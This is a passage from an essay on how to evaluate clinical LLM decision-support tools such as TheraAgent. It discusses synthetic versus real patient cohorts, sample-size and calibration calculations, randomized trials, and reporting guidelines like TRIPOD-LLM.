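The same two methods could therefore have differed by 7 points or by 16, depending on a choice that Chen and colleagues don't justify with data. The lead isn't due to chance. Whatever the results for individual patients were, McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.001 or less for all 400 and about 0.01 or less for the 80 misleading cases. The real cohort was too small to show such a lead. But if only one real case in twenty is misleading, a hospital would gain much less than the headline result suggests.

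TheraAgent scored 75.7% on the real cohort and at least 78.8% on each of the three types of synthetic patient, so no mix of the types would reproduce its result on real patients. If half the synthetic cases were misleading, GPT-4o with retrieval would come close to the 65.7% it scored on real patients, but TheraAgent would still score six points higher than it did on real patients. Chance could explain a difference of that size with 35 patients. The difference could also mean that real records are difficult in ways that none of the three types covers.

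Other synthetic tests are just as sensitive to the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that the models averaged 89% on 50 written cases, but cautions that half of these needed immediate emergency care. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. Hagiwara and colleagues tested six models on two sets of triage cases, one with the proportions of an existing benchmark and one with equal numbers in each category. Two of the models did significantly worse on the equal set.

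One remedy is to take the weights from real patients. Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, started with 3.2 million assessments by Germany's medical on-call service. They sorted a random sample of 50,000 into groups of similar cases, kept 514 groups that covered 96.8% of the sample, and built one typical case for each. Each case is weighted by the size of its group, so an evaluator can estimate how many real callers an error would affect. However, women were over-represented, and the typical cases had on average 4.3 more answered questions than the real ones, which may make them easier.

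The TheraAgent team doesn't have millions of records, but doctors could sort its 35 real patients into the three types without seeing their outcomes. If seven were misleading, the estimated share would be 20%, with an interval of 10% to 36%, which is rough but better than no estimate.

### Do synthetic results carry over?

Apartsin and Aperstein report that most studies of models trained on synthetic clinical communication also test them on synthetic text, so direct comparisons between synthetic and real text are scarce. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data from breast cancer* (Hart and Bergamaschi, 2026) provides the most useful one. It tested how well seven models extracted facts from pathology reports. The models were 94% to 99% accurate on 864 synthetic cases, but found 62% to 88% of the 6,651 facts that experts had annotated in 90 real reports, a drop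 of 11 to 32 points.

Part of this drop comes from comparing two different measures. In 419 of the synthetic cases, the right response was to find nothing, and the models were very good at that. The real reports had annotations only for facts that were present, so Hart and Bergamaschi could measure only recall, which is another name for sensitivity. They also published sensitivity on the synthetic cases, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

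| Model | Synthetic sensitivity | Real recall | Drop in points | Published drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 87.7% | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 96.4% | 83.7% | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 95.1% | 77.6% | 17.5 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.7% | 77.3% | 17.4 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93.3% | 70.4% | 22.9 | 25.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.0% | 67.3% | 24.7 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.2% | 61.8% | 28.4 | 32.0 |

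The choice of measure explains only one to four points of each drop. The difficulty of the text probably explains much of the rest. The synthetic examples in the paper are short fragments about a single fact, while the real reports averaged 74 annotated facts each.

All seven models finished in the same order on the synthetic cases as on the real reports, but the synthetic cases made the differences between them look much smaller. The best and worst models were 8 points apart on synthetic cases and 26 on real reports. A buyer who relied on the synthetic test would have known which model was best, but might have chosen a cheaper one that seemed nearly as good.

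TheraAgent's results are similar. The five methods tested on both real and synthetic patients ranked in the same order, and each scored 10 to 18 points higher on the synthetic patients. Plain GPT-4o, the weakest method, had the largest difference. TheraAgent led GPT-4o with retrieval by 10 points on both sets. This agreement is the best evidence that the synthetic test measured something relevant, but it is weak because second and third place differ by only two of the 70 predictions for real patients, and a different mix of synthetic patients would have changed TheraAgent's lead on that set.

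Hagiwara and colleagues report closer agreement. Across six models, accuracy on their synthetic triage cases correlated at 0.92 with accuracy on 54 cases that people had written from training materials. With only six models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.43 to 0.99. Neither set contains real casualties, so the result shows that LLM-written cases can replace hand-written ones, which saves work, but it doesn't show that accuracy on either kind predicts accuracy at a disaster scene.

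A poor generator can change even the ranking of the models. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compared synthetic questions with human-written ones outside medicine. One generator produced questions that were too easy, so the models' scores bunched together and their ranking agreed less well with the ranking from the human-written test (a rank correlation of 0.75). The questions were probably too easy because they were long and detailed, which helped the models answer.

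Synthetic people can also mislead when used to test tools that talk to patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full scenario, the LLMs named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same LLMs did so less than 34.5% of the time, often because they left out important symptoms or didn't follow a correct suggestion. When Bean and colleagues had LLMs play the users, the simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real users.

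Synthetic records seem to preserve more when they start from a real patient. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) found that rewritten notes supported three prediction tasks about as well as the originals. But the rewritten notes lost fine detail, and F1 for assigning diagnosis codes fell by 4% to 10%. Rewriting the notes in smaller pieces recovered much of that loss. Rewriting real notes gives up some of the privacy advantage, though, and can't supply outcomes that the hospital doesn't have.

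### What synthetic patients are good for

Synthetic patients are most useful for questions about how a tool behaves, where it doesn't matter how common a case is. The kidney-disease benchmark, for example, included RAS inhibitors, blood-pressure drugs that also protect the kidneys. The main guideline recommends starting them in suitable patients with mild to severe kidney disease but makes no such recommendation for those whose kidneys have almost stopped working. Yeh and colleagues deliberately included 20 patients with kidney disease this advanced and set their own rule that the drug was due.

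Grok 4.1 Fast followed the rule in 17 of the 20 cases, GPT-5.4 in 11, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1 in 2 each. Their stated reasons were quite consistent. GPT-5.4 recommended the drug for all 11 patients who weren't on dialysis and none of the 9 who were. Gemini and DeepSeek also withheld it from most patients who weren't on dialysis, usually because of high potassium or the risk of sudden kidney injury. Since the guideline leaves the question open, Yeh and colleagues don't count any of these policies as unsafe.

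Without these 20 patients, all four models found 96.5% to 100% of the omissions and would have looked interchangeable to a buyer. A cohort of 35 real patients might not include anyone like them. The Wilson intervals for 17 of 20 (64% to 95%) and 2 of 20 (3% to 30%) don't overlap, so even a few well-chosen cases can reveal a large difference in policy. The overall scores are much less informative, because every synthetic patient had high blood pressure and only 5% had heart failure, compared with perhaps 25% to 35% in a real registry. Yeh and colleagues conclude that their findings support the evaluation method, not the readiness of any model.

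The same approach suits rare combinations of findings. If only one patient in 200 has both high PSMA uptake and failing kidneys, a hospital would have to search thousands of records to find 20 such patients. A team can write 20 synthetic cases in a day and check whether the tool's output mentions the kidneys.

A team can also copy a record, change one fact and compare the tool's two answers. If it adds liver metastases to a TheraAgent patient, the predicted outlook shouldn't improve. If it translates the notes or reorders the laboratory results, the prediction shouldn't change. These tests don't need a true outcome, so they avoid most of the circularity. The team could check directly for the error GPT-4o made with the 68-year-old man by adding and removing bone metastases and changing nothing else.

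*VeriSim* (2026) makes simulated patients communicate less clearly without changing their illness. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 78.4% to 62.8% for Meditron-70B, a medical LLM, and from 64.2% to 41.8% for the smaller BioMistral-7B. The gap between the two models grew from 14.2 to 21.0 percentage points, so the clean synthetic cases had understated it.

Researchers can plant faults in written records too. May, Greß and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, had LLMs write letters about invented lung cancer patients from a fixed table of facts. A different LLM then recovered the facts from 40 letters with more than 99% accuracy. Next, the team put a typing error, a contradiction and a missing value into each of 40 letters. They found that a person was still important for resolving the problems the model flagged in these letters.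 That finding is probably more useful to a hospital than the accuracy figure.

Finally, synthetic cases make good regression tests, which developers rerun after every change to check that nothing has broken. If a hospital moved TheraAgent from GPT-4o to a newer model, it could rerun all 400 patients overnight and have a doctor read the ones whose predictions had changed. Past mistakes make especially valuable tests. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* built its cases from real patients whose wrong triage had been reported to regulators. The symptom checker was right about 91% of them. A developer can also turn every failure that users report into a permanent test, though a high score on those tests means less if the tool was tuned to pass them.

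### Why 435 is not the sample size

Chen and colleagues rightly report TheraAgent's results on real and synthetic patients separately. Pooling all 435 patients would give an accuracy of about 86%, with an interval of roughly 82% to 89%, which excludes the 75.7% measured on real patients.

With *n* real patients, *s* synthetic ones, and observed accuracies *p*ᵣ and *p*ₛ, the pooled accuracy exceeds the real one by

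*s* / (*n* + *s*) × (*p*ₛ − *p*ᵣ)

Here that is 400/435 × 11.3, or 10.4 points, because real patients have only 8% of the weight. If the team added another 3,600 synthetic patients, the real patients' weight would fall below 1%, and the pooled accuracy would nearly equal the accuracy on synthetic patients. Adding synthetic cases narrows the interval but moves it further from the accuracy on real patients, which is what a hospital needs to know.

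One compromise is to count each synthetic patient as a fraction of a real one. At 5%, the 400 synthetic patients would count as 20 real ones, and the estimate for PSA response would rise from 77.1% to 80.7%. But the two datasets don't show whether the right fraction is 5% or zero. To choose it, the team would need to know how well accuracy on synthetic patients predicts accuracy on real ones for this task, which would require data from more real patients.

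Prediction-powered inference, which uses a few reliable scores to correct many easily obtained ones, can't fix the pooled figure either. It requires the reliably scored cases to be a random sample from the same population as the other cases, but TheraAgent's real and synthetic patients come from different populations. The only correction available is the difference between their average scores, and applying it to the synthetic accuracy gives 87.0 + (75.7 − 87.0) = 75.7%. The synthetic accuracy cancels out, so the result is just the accuracy on the 35 real patients, with the same uncertainty.

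The method could work with 400 more real patients who had started treatment too recently for their one-year survival to be known. The team could run the tool on all 435 patients and use an early fall in PSA as a stand-in for survival in the 400. If the 35 patients with known outcomes were a random sample of the whole group, the team could then use them to correct for the stand-in's errors. If the squared correlation between scores based on the stand-in and scores based on true survival were 0.4, the 435 patients would provide about as much information as 55 with known outcomes, so the extra 400 would add the equivalent of about 20.

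## How many patients the next study needs

The right size for a follow-up to a 35-patient study depends on the decision it has to inform. A team deciding whether to spend another year on TheraAgent needs only a rough estimate of its accuracy. A hospital choosing between TheraAgent and GPT-4o with retrieval needs to know how the two compare on the same patients. A doctor who might withhold lutetium therapy because of an unfavorable forecast needs to know how often such forecasts are wrong, and a study can measure that only in the patients who receive them.

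The table gives the number of patients needed to answer several such questions. The figures come from standard formulas that assume patients are independent, so a study in which many patients share a doctor needs the listed number multiplied by the design effect.

| What the study has to show | Assumptions | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy to within 10 points | Accuracy near 80% | 62 |
| Accuracy to within 5 points | Accuracy near 80% | 246 |
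| Accuracy above 70% | True accuracy 80%, 80% power | 153 |
| A gain over a baseline | True gain 10 points, 30% discordant, 80% power | 234 |
| A gain over a baseline | True gain 5 points, 30% discordant, 80% power | 940 |
| Harmful errors below 1% | None seen | 299 |
| Harmful errors below 1% | One seen | 473 |

Power is the chance that a study gets a significant result if its assumptions are true. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect.

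### Accuracy, gains and harm

The first two rows turn the Wald formula around. For an expected accuracy *p* and a margin *m*,

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

The Wald formula works well enough for planning when accuracy is near 80%, although Wald intervals are a poor way to report a small study. If the tool is right about 50 of the 62 patients, the Wilson interval is 69% to 89%, which is about the intended width. A team with no idea what accuracy to expect can use 50%, which requires the most patients (97 for a 10-point margin and 385 for a 5-point one).

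A margin of error of 10 points may still be too wide to decide whether to adopt a tool. If a hospital requires accuracy above 70% and the tool's true accuracy is 80%, a test on 62 patients has only about a 40% chance of giving a confidence interval entirely above 70%. Raising that chance to 80% takes 153 patients.

For a comparison with a baseline, let *g* be the true gain and *d* the share of patients whom only one of the two methods gets right. The number needed for 80% power on McNemar's test is about

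*n* = (1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*²

TheraAgent led GPT-4o with retrieval by 10 points overall. If the true lead is that large and the two disagree on 30% of patients, confirming it would take 234 patients, nearly seven times the original cohort. If they disagree on only 15%, 116 would be enough. The next team needs the discordant counts to choose a sample size, which is another reason for a small study to publish them.

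Planning the next study around the gain from the last one is risky, because statistically significant gains from small studies are usually overestimates. A team that expects a gain of 20 points would recruit 57 patients. If the true gain is 10 points, that study has only about a 28% chance of detecting it.

The figure of 299 for harm comes from the zero-event bound, so a single harmful error means the tool fails. A tool that harms one patient in 200, half the limit, would get through 299 patients without a harmful error only 22% of the time. Even a tool that harms one in 1,000 would fail about a quarter of the time. Unless the team expects the tool to be far safer than the limit, it should allow for at least one harmful error, which takes 473 patients, or two, which takes 628.

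### Patients with and without the outcome

Sensitivity and specificity each need their own group of patients. If both are near 80%, measuring each to within 10 percentage points takes 62 patients with the outcome and 62 without. In TheraAgent's cohort, 37% of patients died within a year, so a study would need about 167 patients to include 62 such deaths. For a condition that affects 5% of patients, it would need 1,240.

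Calibration is harder to measure. The traditional advice comes from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*. They tested six published prediction models on samples of different sizes, drawn repeatedly from a large dataset. They concluded that external validation, which means testing an unchanged model on new patients, needs at least 100 patients with the event being predicted, and ideally 200 or more. Observing 100 deaths within a year of lutetium therapy would take about 270 patients.

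Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept this rule as a starting point but object that it ignores the model and the setting. Two models tested on the same number of events can give results of very different precision, depending on how widely their predictions are spread. They propose calculating the sample size separately for four measures and using the largest:

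- The observed/expected ratio is the number of events that happened divided by the number the model predicted. It should be 1.
- The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are too extreme. It should also be 1, and a value below 1 means that high risks are too high and low risks too low.
- The c statistic is another name for AUROC.
- Net benefit gives credit for correctly identified patients and subtracts a penalty for false alarms.

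For each measure, the researchers choose how wide an interval they can accept. They also have to guess what share of patients will have the event, how well the model will perform, and how its predicted risks will be distributed. The original development study is usually the best source for these guesses.

The worked example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will get worse. The expected proportion who get worse is 43%, and the expected c statistic is 0.77.

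| Measure | Interval width wanted | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| c statistic | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardized net benefit, at a 30% risk threshold | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

The study therefore needs 949 patients. (Anyone who copies the line of code printed in the article should change the first width from 0.12 to 0.22, which is the value that gives 423.)

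Riley and colleagues simulated many studies of a perfectly calibrated model and drew a calibration curve for each. With 100 patients, the curves were almost useless. At a predicted risk of 90%, the apparent risk ranged from about 60% to 100%. With 233 patients, enough for 100 events, the curves still differed by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of the range. With 949 patients, they differed by 5 to 15 points. Increasing the number to 2,137 narrowed this only to 5 to 10 points, and Riley and colleagues thought the increase would be hard to justify. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) also found simulation more reliable than rules of thumb.

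Nobody can yet do the full calculation for TheraAgent, because it requires probabilities and Chen and colleagues published yes-or-no predictions. The c statistic (AUROC) alone gives a rough estimate. If the tool produced probabilities that separated survivors from other patients about as well as the Bellmunt score does (an AUROC of 0.71), an interval 0.1 wide around the c statistic would take about 436 patients. Riley and colleagues suggest a pilot study when the distribution of predictions is unknown, and say its patients can count towards the final sample. A cohort of 35 could serve as that pilot, as long as the team doesn't change the tool after seeing the results.

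### Getting more from scarce patients

Many teams can't recruit 200 patients, let alone 949, but the design of a study can make each patient more informative.

The easiest improvement is to freeze the tool and then enroll every eligible patient in order from a fixed date. This is called consecutive recruitment, and it stops the team from choosing, even unintentionally, the patients with tidy records. *An explainable multi-agent system for syncope diagnosis and prognosis* (Furlan, 2026) enrolled 266 consecutive patients who came to three hospitals after fainting, and recorded what happened to them over 30 days. In contrast, the heart-valve study of 80 patients included only those with sufficiently digitized records, and every patient in TheraAgent's cohort had completed several cycles of therapy.

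A tool with a growing memory will change during a study, but the team can fix the rule for updating the memory beforehand. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* with a program that predicts when hospital staff will reject an LLM's answer. They compared 31 combinations of inputs on earlier data, chose the best one, kept it fixed, and tested it on 19 weeks of new queries. Each week the program made its predictions before learning from that week's feedback. Its AUROC was 0.72 (interval 0.67 to 0.77). TheraAgent's team could test its memory the same way.

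**Silent running** means the tool makes predictions during normal care that doctors don't see. It exposes the tool to missing reports and late laboratory results without putting patients at risk. It also prevents the anchoring that affected the NHS medication study, where the clinician could see the tool's output. If doctors used TheraAgent's forecasts to withhold therapy from patients it predicted would respond poorly, nobody would find out whether those patients would have responded, so the tool's most important errors would go undetected. Silent running avoids this, but it can't show how doctors would react to the advice.

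Recruiting from **several hospitals** helps more than the number of patients suggests. Suppose a tool is 80% accurate on average, but its true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. Testing more patients at one hospital only gives a better estimate for that hospital. With *H* hospitals and *n* patients in total, the standard error for the average hospital is

√( 0.05²/*H* + (0.16 − 0.05²)/*n* )

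With 240 patients from one hospital, the margin is ±11 points. A study of 62 patients spread evenly over four hospitals has the same margin, so adding three hospitals makes up for having 178 fewer patients. With 240 patients from four hospitals, the margin falls to ±7 points.

**Stopping rules** can reduce the number of patients needed when the answer becomes clear early, but the team has to set them in advance. If the team checks for significance at five equally spaced points and stops at the first *p* below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. A common fix is to require *p* below about 0.016 at every check. The 234-patient comparison would then need up to about 290 patients, but it could end much sooner if the gain was large.

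Stopping for harm is simpler. A team that needs 299 patients without a harmful error can stop at the first such error, because that plan has already failed. If the tool makes harmful errors for 5% of patients, the first will occur after 20 patients on average, so few people take part in testing a dangerous tool.

A **Bayesian analysis** combines the new data with a prior, a statement of what the team thought likely before the test. Take a sceptical prior for the gain over a baseline, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. It implies that gains above 10 points are rare. If *s* is the standard error of the observed gain, then

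estimated gain = observed gain × 5² / (5² + *s*²)

TheraAgent beat GPT-4o with retrieval by 11.4 points on PSA response. If the discordant patients split 7 to 3, the standard error of that difference is 8.8 points. The next table compares the sceptical prior with a much wider one, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Result | Sceptical prior | Open prior |
|---|---|---|
| 35 patients, gain of 11.4 points | 2.8 points, 74% chance the tool is better | 9.6 points, 88% chance |
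| 234 patients, gain of 10 points | 6.7 points, 99% chance | 9.7 points, over 99% chance |

With 35 patients, the conclusion of a Bayesian analysis depends heavily on the prior. With 234, a sceptic and an enthusiast would both conclude that the tool is better, though they would still disagree somewhat about how much. The team should publish its prior before the results arrive, since otherwise it could pick the one that gives the answer it wants. A Bayesian analysis can't make up for having too few patients, but it does show how much of the conclusion comes from the prior.

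### Why accuracy can't show that patients benefit

Compared with treating everyone, the invented tool from the first section would spare seven of its 40 patients a useless treatment and deny three others a useful one. Its accuracy is 72.5% whatever the drug, but whether that is a good trade depends on the drug. Doctors who would treat anyone with at least a 30% chance of responding are in effect counting each needless treatment as 3/7 as bad as a missed responder. The seven spared patients then exactly offset the three missed ones, so the tool has the same net benefit as treating everyone. If the drug is mild and doctors would treat at a 10% chance, using the tool is worse than treating everyone.

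The choice of what to score matters too, because a study that reports only agreement with guidelines can miss harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used an LLM tool in 2024. The tool's management advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the physicians found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes.

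Decision support can help patients only if doctors use it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, a tool built on several LLMs, in a hospital emergency department. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that the study followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. The share of doctors using the tool fell from 68% to 30%, and the odds of a doctor opening it were 28% lower with each extra hour on shift.

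Low use also makes any benefit harder to detect. If a tool helps only when doctors open it, and they open it for 30% of patients, the average effect is 30% of what it would be if they opened it for everyone. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 11 times as many patients (1/0.3²).

The direct way to measure benefit is a randomized trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest so far, with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The patients saw 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. About half the officers, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o tool that checked their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The team randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who had learned from the tool's advice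 might use that knowledge on later patients who were supposed to get ordinary care.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral or a missed diagnosis. It happened to 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the other group. But the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The interval for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

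The tool did improve the officers' work. In 2,000 consultations that experts reviewed, officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 71% higher odds for the treatment plan. The study suggests possible reasons why patients didn't clearly benefit. Experts rated the advice behind 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. Most primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does, so the tool had few bad outcomes to prevent.

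Measuring benefit takes many more patients than measuring accuracy. The trial team planned for about 9,000 patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a very large effect. They assumed a design effect of 1.5, which with 90 patients per officer corresponds to a correlation of only 0.006 between patients of the same officer. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission or death would take more than 100,000 patients, according to a later calculation. Agweyu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the lack of a difference in serious harm as proof of equal safety.

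McKinney and colleagues point out that researchers can easily attribute a change in the notes to an LLM, but patients care more about outcomes like death, which depend on many other things. Most trials are much smaller than the Kenyan one. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, found 19 published trials of AI in primary care, eight of them with LLMs. The median trial had 335 participants, and 11 of the 19 reported a positive main result. Because the trials were so small, I expect some of the positive results to be overestimates.

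A trial of TheraAgent would be easier in one respect, because its outcomes are common. If half of patients respond to the therapy and doctors using the tool could raise that to 60% by choosing patients better, the trial would need roughly 390 treated patients in each group. But the response rate could also rise just because doctors refused to treat borderline patients, some of whom would have benefited. The trial would therefore have to count everyone the doctors considered for therapy, including those they turned away.

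### When a small study is enough

A few dozen people can be enough for a study when the effect is very large. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students who diagnosed written cases. Students with an LLM chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. If each student had diagnosed one case, about 18 students in each group would have been enough to detect this difference. On one of the cases, 85.3% of the students with an LLM were right and none of the others were. The result is convincing for students and written cases, but it doesn't show that experienced doctors would gain as much with real patients.

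Testing feasibility is another good reason to start small. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* describes a prospective study of 32 consecutive adults who received their usual care while the researchers compared ChatGPT-4 with the doctors on four tasks, from taking a history to deciding where the patient should go next. Before researchers recruit 900 patients, a study like this can show whether patients agree to take part, whether the records arrive in time, and whether the tool can read the hospital's laboratory format and return an answer.

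Small studies are also good at finding failures. A test on 35 patients has a 97% chance of revealing a problem that affects one patient in ten and an 83% chance of revealing one that affects one in twenty, though it would probably miss a problem that affects one in a hundred. Unell and colleagues note that interest is growing in small, often qualitative studies of AI systems in real use because these reveal kinds of failure that average benchmark scores hide. One clear example can show developers that a problem exists, even if nobody yet knows how common it is.

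The case for a small study is strongest for rare diseases, where the alternative may be no study. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* used 40 cases, which 42 physicians diagnosed first alone and then with an LLM's suggestions. Having many physicians helps show how doctors differ, but the study still has only 40 cases. The physicians also saw each case twice on the same day, so part of any improvement could come from a second look. For a rare disease, the best plan is probably for several hospitals to test the same fixed version of a tool and publish their counts. Seven hospitals with 35 patients each would have 245 patients in total, about the number needed to measure an accuracy of 80% to within 5 percentage points.

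The rarity of suitable patients is a weaker justification for TheraAgent's small sample. Büttner and colleagues tested the Bellmunt score on 243 patients who had the same therapy at one hospital. A study large enough to check TheraAgent's 10-point lead over retrieval therefore looks feasible, although not every hospital has treated that many patients and the records may lack the free-text reports that TheraAgent reads.

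In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, Roeschl and colleagues instead assume that their cohort of 80 heart-valve patients was large enough "given the clear trends we observed". They asked nine LLMs to choose between open surgery and a catheter procedure, and compared the answers with those of the hospital's heart team. With the original medical reports, the best model reached a kappa of only 0.22. With summaries written by physicians and an extract from the guidelines, the best result was 0.63.

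I think the argument works for that finding. A kappa from 80 patients is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 0.41, and most of the models improved in the same way. However, the models were all tested on the same 80 patients, so their similar improvement is weaker evidence than nine separate studies would be. The argument doesn't work for the study's finding that the best LLMs "drew level" with a simple flowchart based on the guidelines. With 80 patients, either could still be noticeably better than the other. Showing that two methods are about equal requires a narrow interval, and therefore many more patients than showing that a large difference exists.

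Small studies are most powerful when they contradict a strong claim. If a company advertises a tool as 99% accurate and a hospital finds three errors in its first 35 patients, the hospital has good reason to reject the claim without recruiting more patients. If the claim were true for patients like these, three or more errors would happen only about once in 200 such tests, and the Wilson interval for 32 of 35 is 78% to 97%. The same 35 patients couldn't have confirmed the claim, because even a perfect score would have left a true accuracy of about 90% possible.

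## How to report a small test, and what regulators ask

Chen and colleagues could answer many of the open questions about TheraAgent by publishing more details of their test, without testing it on more patients.

Reporting guidelines are checklists meant to get such details into print, but authors have to follow them only where a journal or funder insists. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is the closest fit for LLM tools, with 19 main items and 50 sub-items. It extends the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), a checklist for clinical prediction models. That checklist's developers didn't consider LLMs but thought many of its principles would apply to them. A third checklist, DECIDE-AI, covers clinicians' first small-scale use of a tool in live care. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins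 and colleagues, 2025) reprints it in full.

A team can complete every item on a TRIPOD checklist and still have run a poor study. Both TRIPOD papers warn that the checklists aren't tools for judging quality.

### What to publish

The table lists what a reader needs in order to check a small test, with the closest guideline items.

| Information | Closest guideline items | In the TheraAgent paper? |
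|---|---|---|
| True and false positives and negatives for each method | None. TRIPOD-LLM 16a and 16d cover only the numbers of patients and outcomes | No |
| Every method's answer for every patient | None. TRIPOD-LLM 14e covers whether the data are available | No |
| Confidence intervals | TRIPOD+AI 23a | No |
| How the team chose the patients, and how many | TRIPOD+AI 6b and 10, DECIDE-AI 3a | Partly |
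| Exact model version and test dates | TRIPOD-LLM 6a and 7c | Model name only |
| Number of runs, and settings such as temperature | TRIPOD-LLM 6c covers settings and consistency | No |
| Every version of the tool tried | TRIPOD-LLM 9a and 9b cover how the team developed its prompts | No |
| What the memory held at each prediction | None. TRIPOD-LLM 18 and DECIDE-AI 11 cover changes to a tool | No |
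| How the team made the synthetic patients | TRIPOD-LLM 5a and 5b cover data sources in general | Partly |
| Separate results for real and synthetic patients | None | Yes |

TRIPOD-LLM has no item on confidence intervals and none on justifying the sample size, although TRIPOD+AI has both. Its closest item is 19b, which includes statistical uncertainty among the limitations to discuss. TRIPOD-LLM may omit these items because it also covers tasks that have no standard sample-size calculation, such as summarizing notes and answering patients' messages. A team that predicts outcomes, as TheraAgent's does, should complete both checklists. TRIPOD+AI also has a short version for abstracts, which includes the number of patients, the number of outcome events and the confidence intervals.

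The gap on memory is harder to fill from existing reporting items. Gallifant and colleagues say that studies should record whether the model was frozen or changed during data collection. That is enough for a tool whose developers update it twice a year, but TheraAgent's memory can change after every patient. For each prediction, a reader therefore needs to know which stored cases the tool retrieved and whether they were real patients, synthetic ones or the patient under test.

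None of the three checklists mentions synthetic patients. A useful description of them would give the generating model, its prompts and templates, the number of patients per template, the rule that assigned each outcome, and how many records the checkers rejected. It should also define "misleading", since that label accounts for much of TheraAgent's lead. Better still, the team could publish all 400 records.

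The 35-row file suggested earlier for the real patients would be more useful if it gave the two true outcomes and each method's answer (yes, no or blank) instead of a tick or a cross. A reader could then rebuild every confusion matrix and see whether two patients got no answer. The file needs no ages, dates or scan findings, though the hospital would still have to check that a list of deaths among so few people couldn't identify anyone.

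TRIPOD-LLM may eventually fill some of these gaps. Its developers planned for an expert panel to review the checklist every three months, so authors should use the latest online version.

### Do checklists change what papers report?

Suh and colleagues compared 124 radiology LLM papers published before 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online, with 122 published between then and the end of 2024.

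| Reported in the paper | Before (124 papers) | After (122 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 33 (27%) | 35 (29%) |
| Date the team used the model | 46 (37%) | 42 (34%) |
| Full prompts | 64 (52%) | 37 (30%) |
| Number of attempts per question | 34 (27%) | 22 (18%) |
| Temperature or similar settings | 17 (14%) | 24 (20%) |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant change was a fall in the share of papers that reported their full prompts. Part of that fall came from more papers giving examples of their prompts instead, up from 26% to 40%. Statistical reporting was weak throughout. Of the 82 papers that compared three or more models or people, only 15 adjusted their *p*-values.

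This comparison can't show whether the checklist works. The later papers all came out within about five months of it, and most of the research for them was probably finished before the checklist was available. A fair test would use papers from 2026. The figures do show how little readers could count on papers to report before the guidelines could have had an effect.

Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues scored 19 early clinical studies of AI for glaucoma against the DECIDE-AI checklist. The studies covered 85% of the general items, such as objectives and conflicts of interest, but only 30% of those specific to AI. None cited the checklist, though nine of the 19 came out before it was published in May 2022. The gap between the two percentages suggests that researchers do report what journals have long expected of them.

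Studies also often omit repeated runs. Gorenshtein and colleagues found that most of the 31 infectious-disease studies they reviewed asked each question only once, and they were concerned that some teams reported only the model's best responses.

The TheraAgent paper dates from March 2026, well after all these checklists, but gives none of the five details in the radiology table. Chen and colleagues promise to release their code on acceptance. The code could supply the prompts and settings, but probably not the test dates.

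### A headline claim, rewritten

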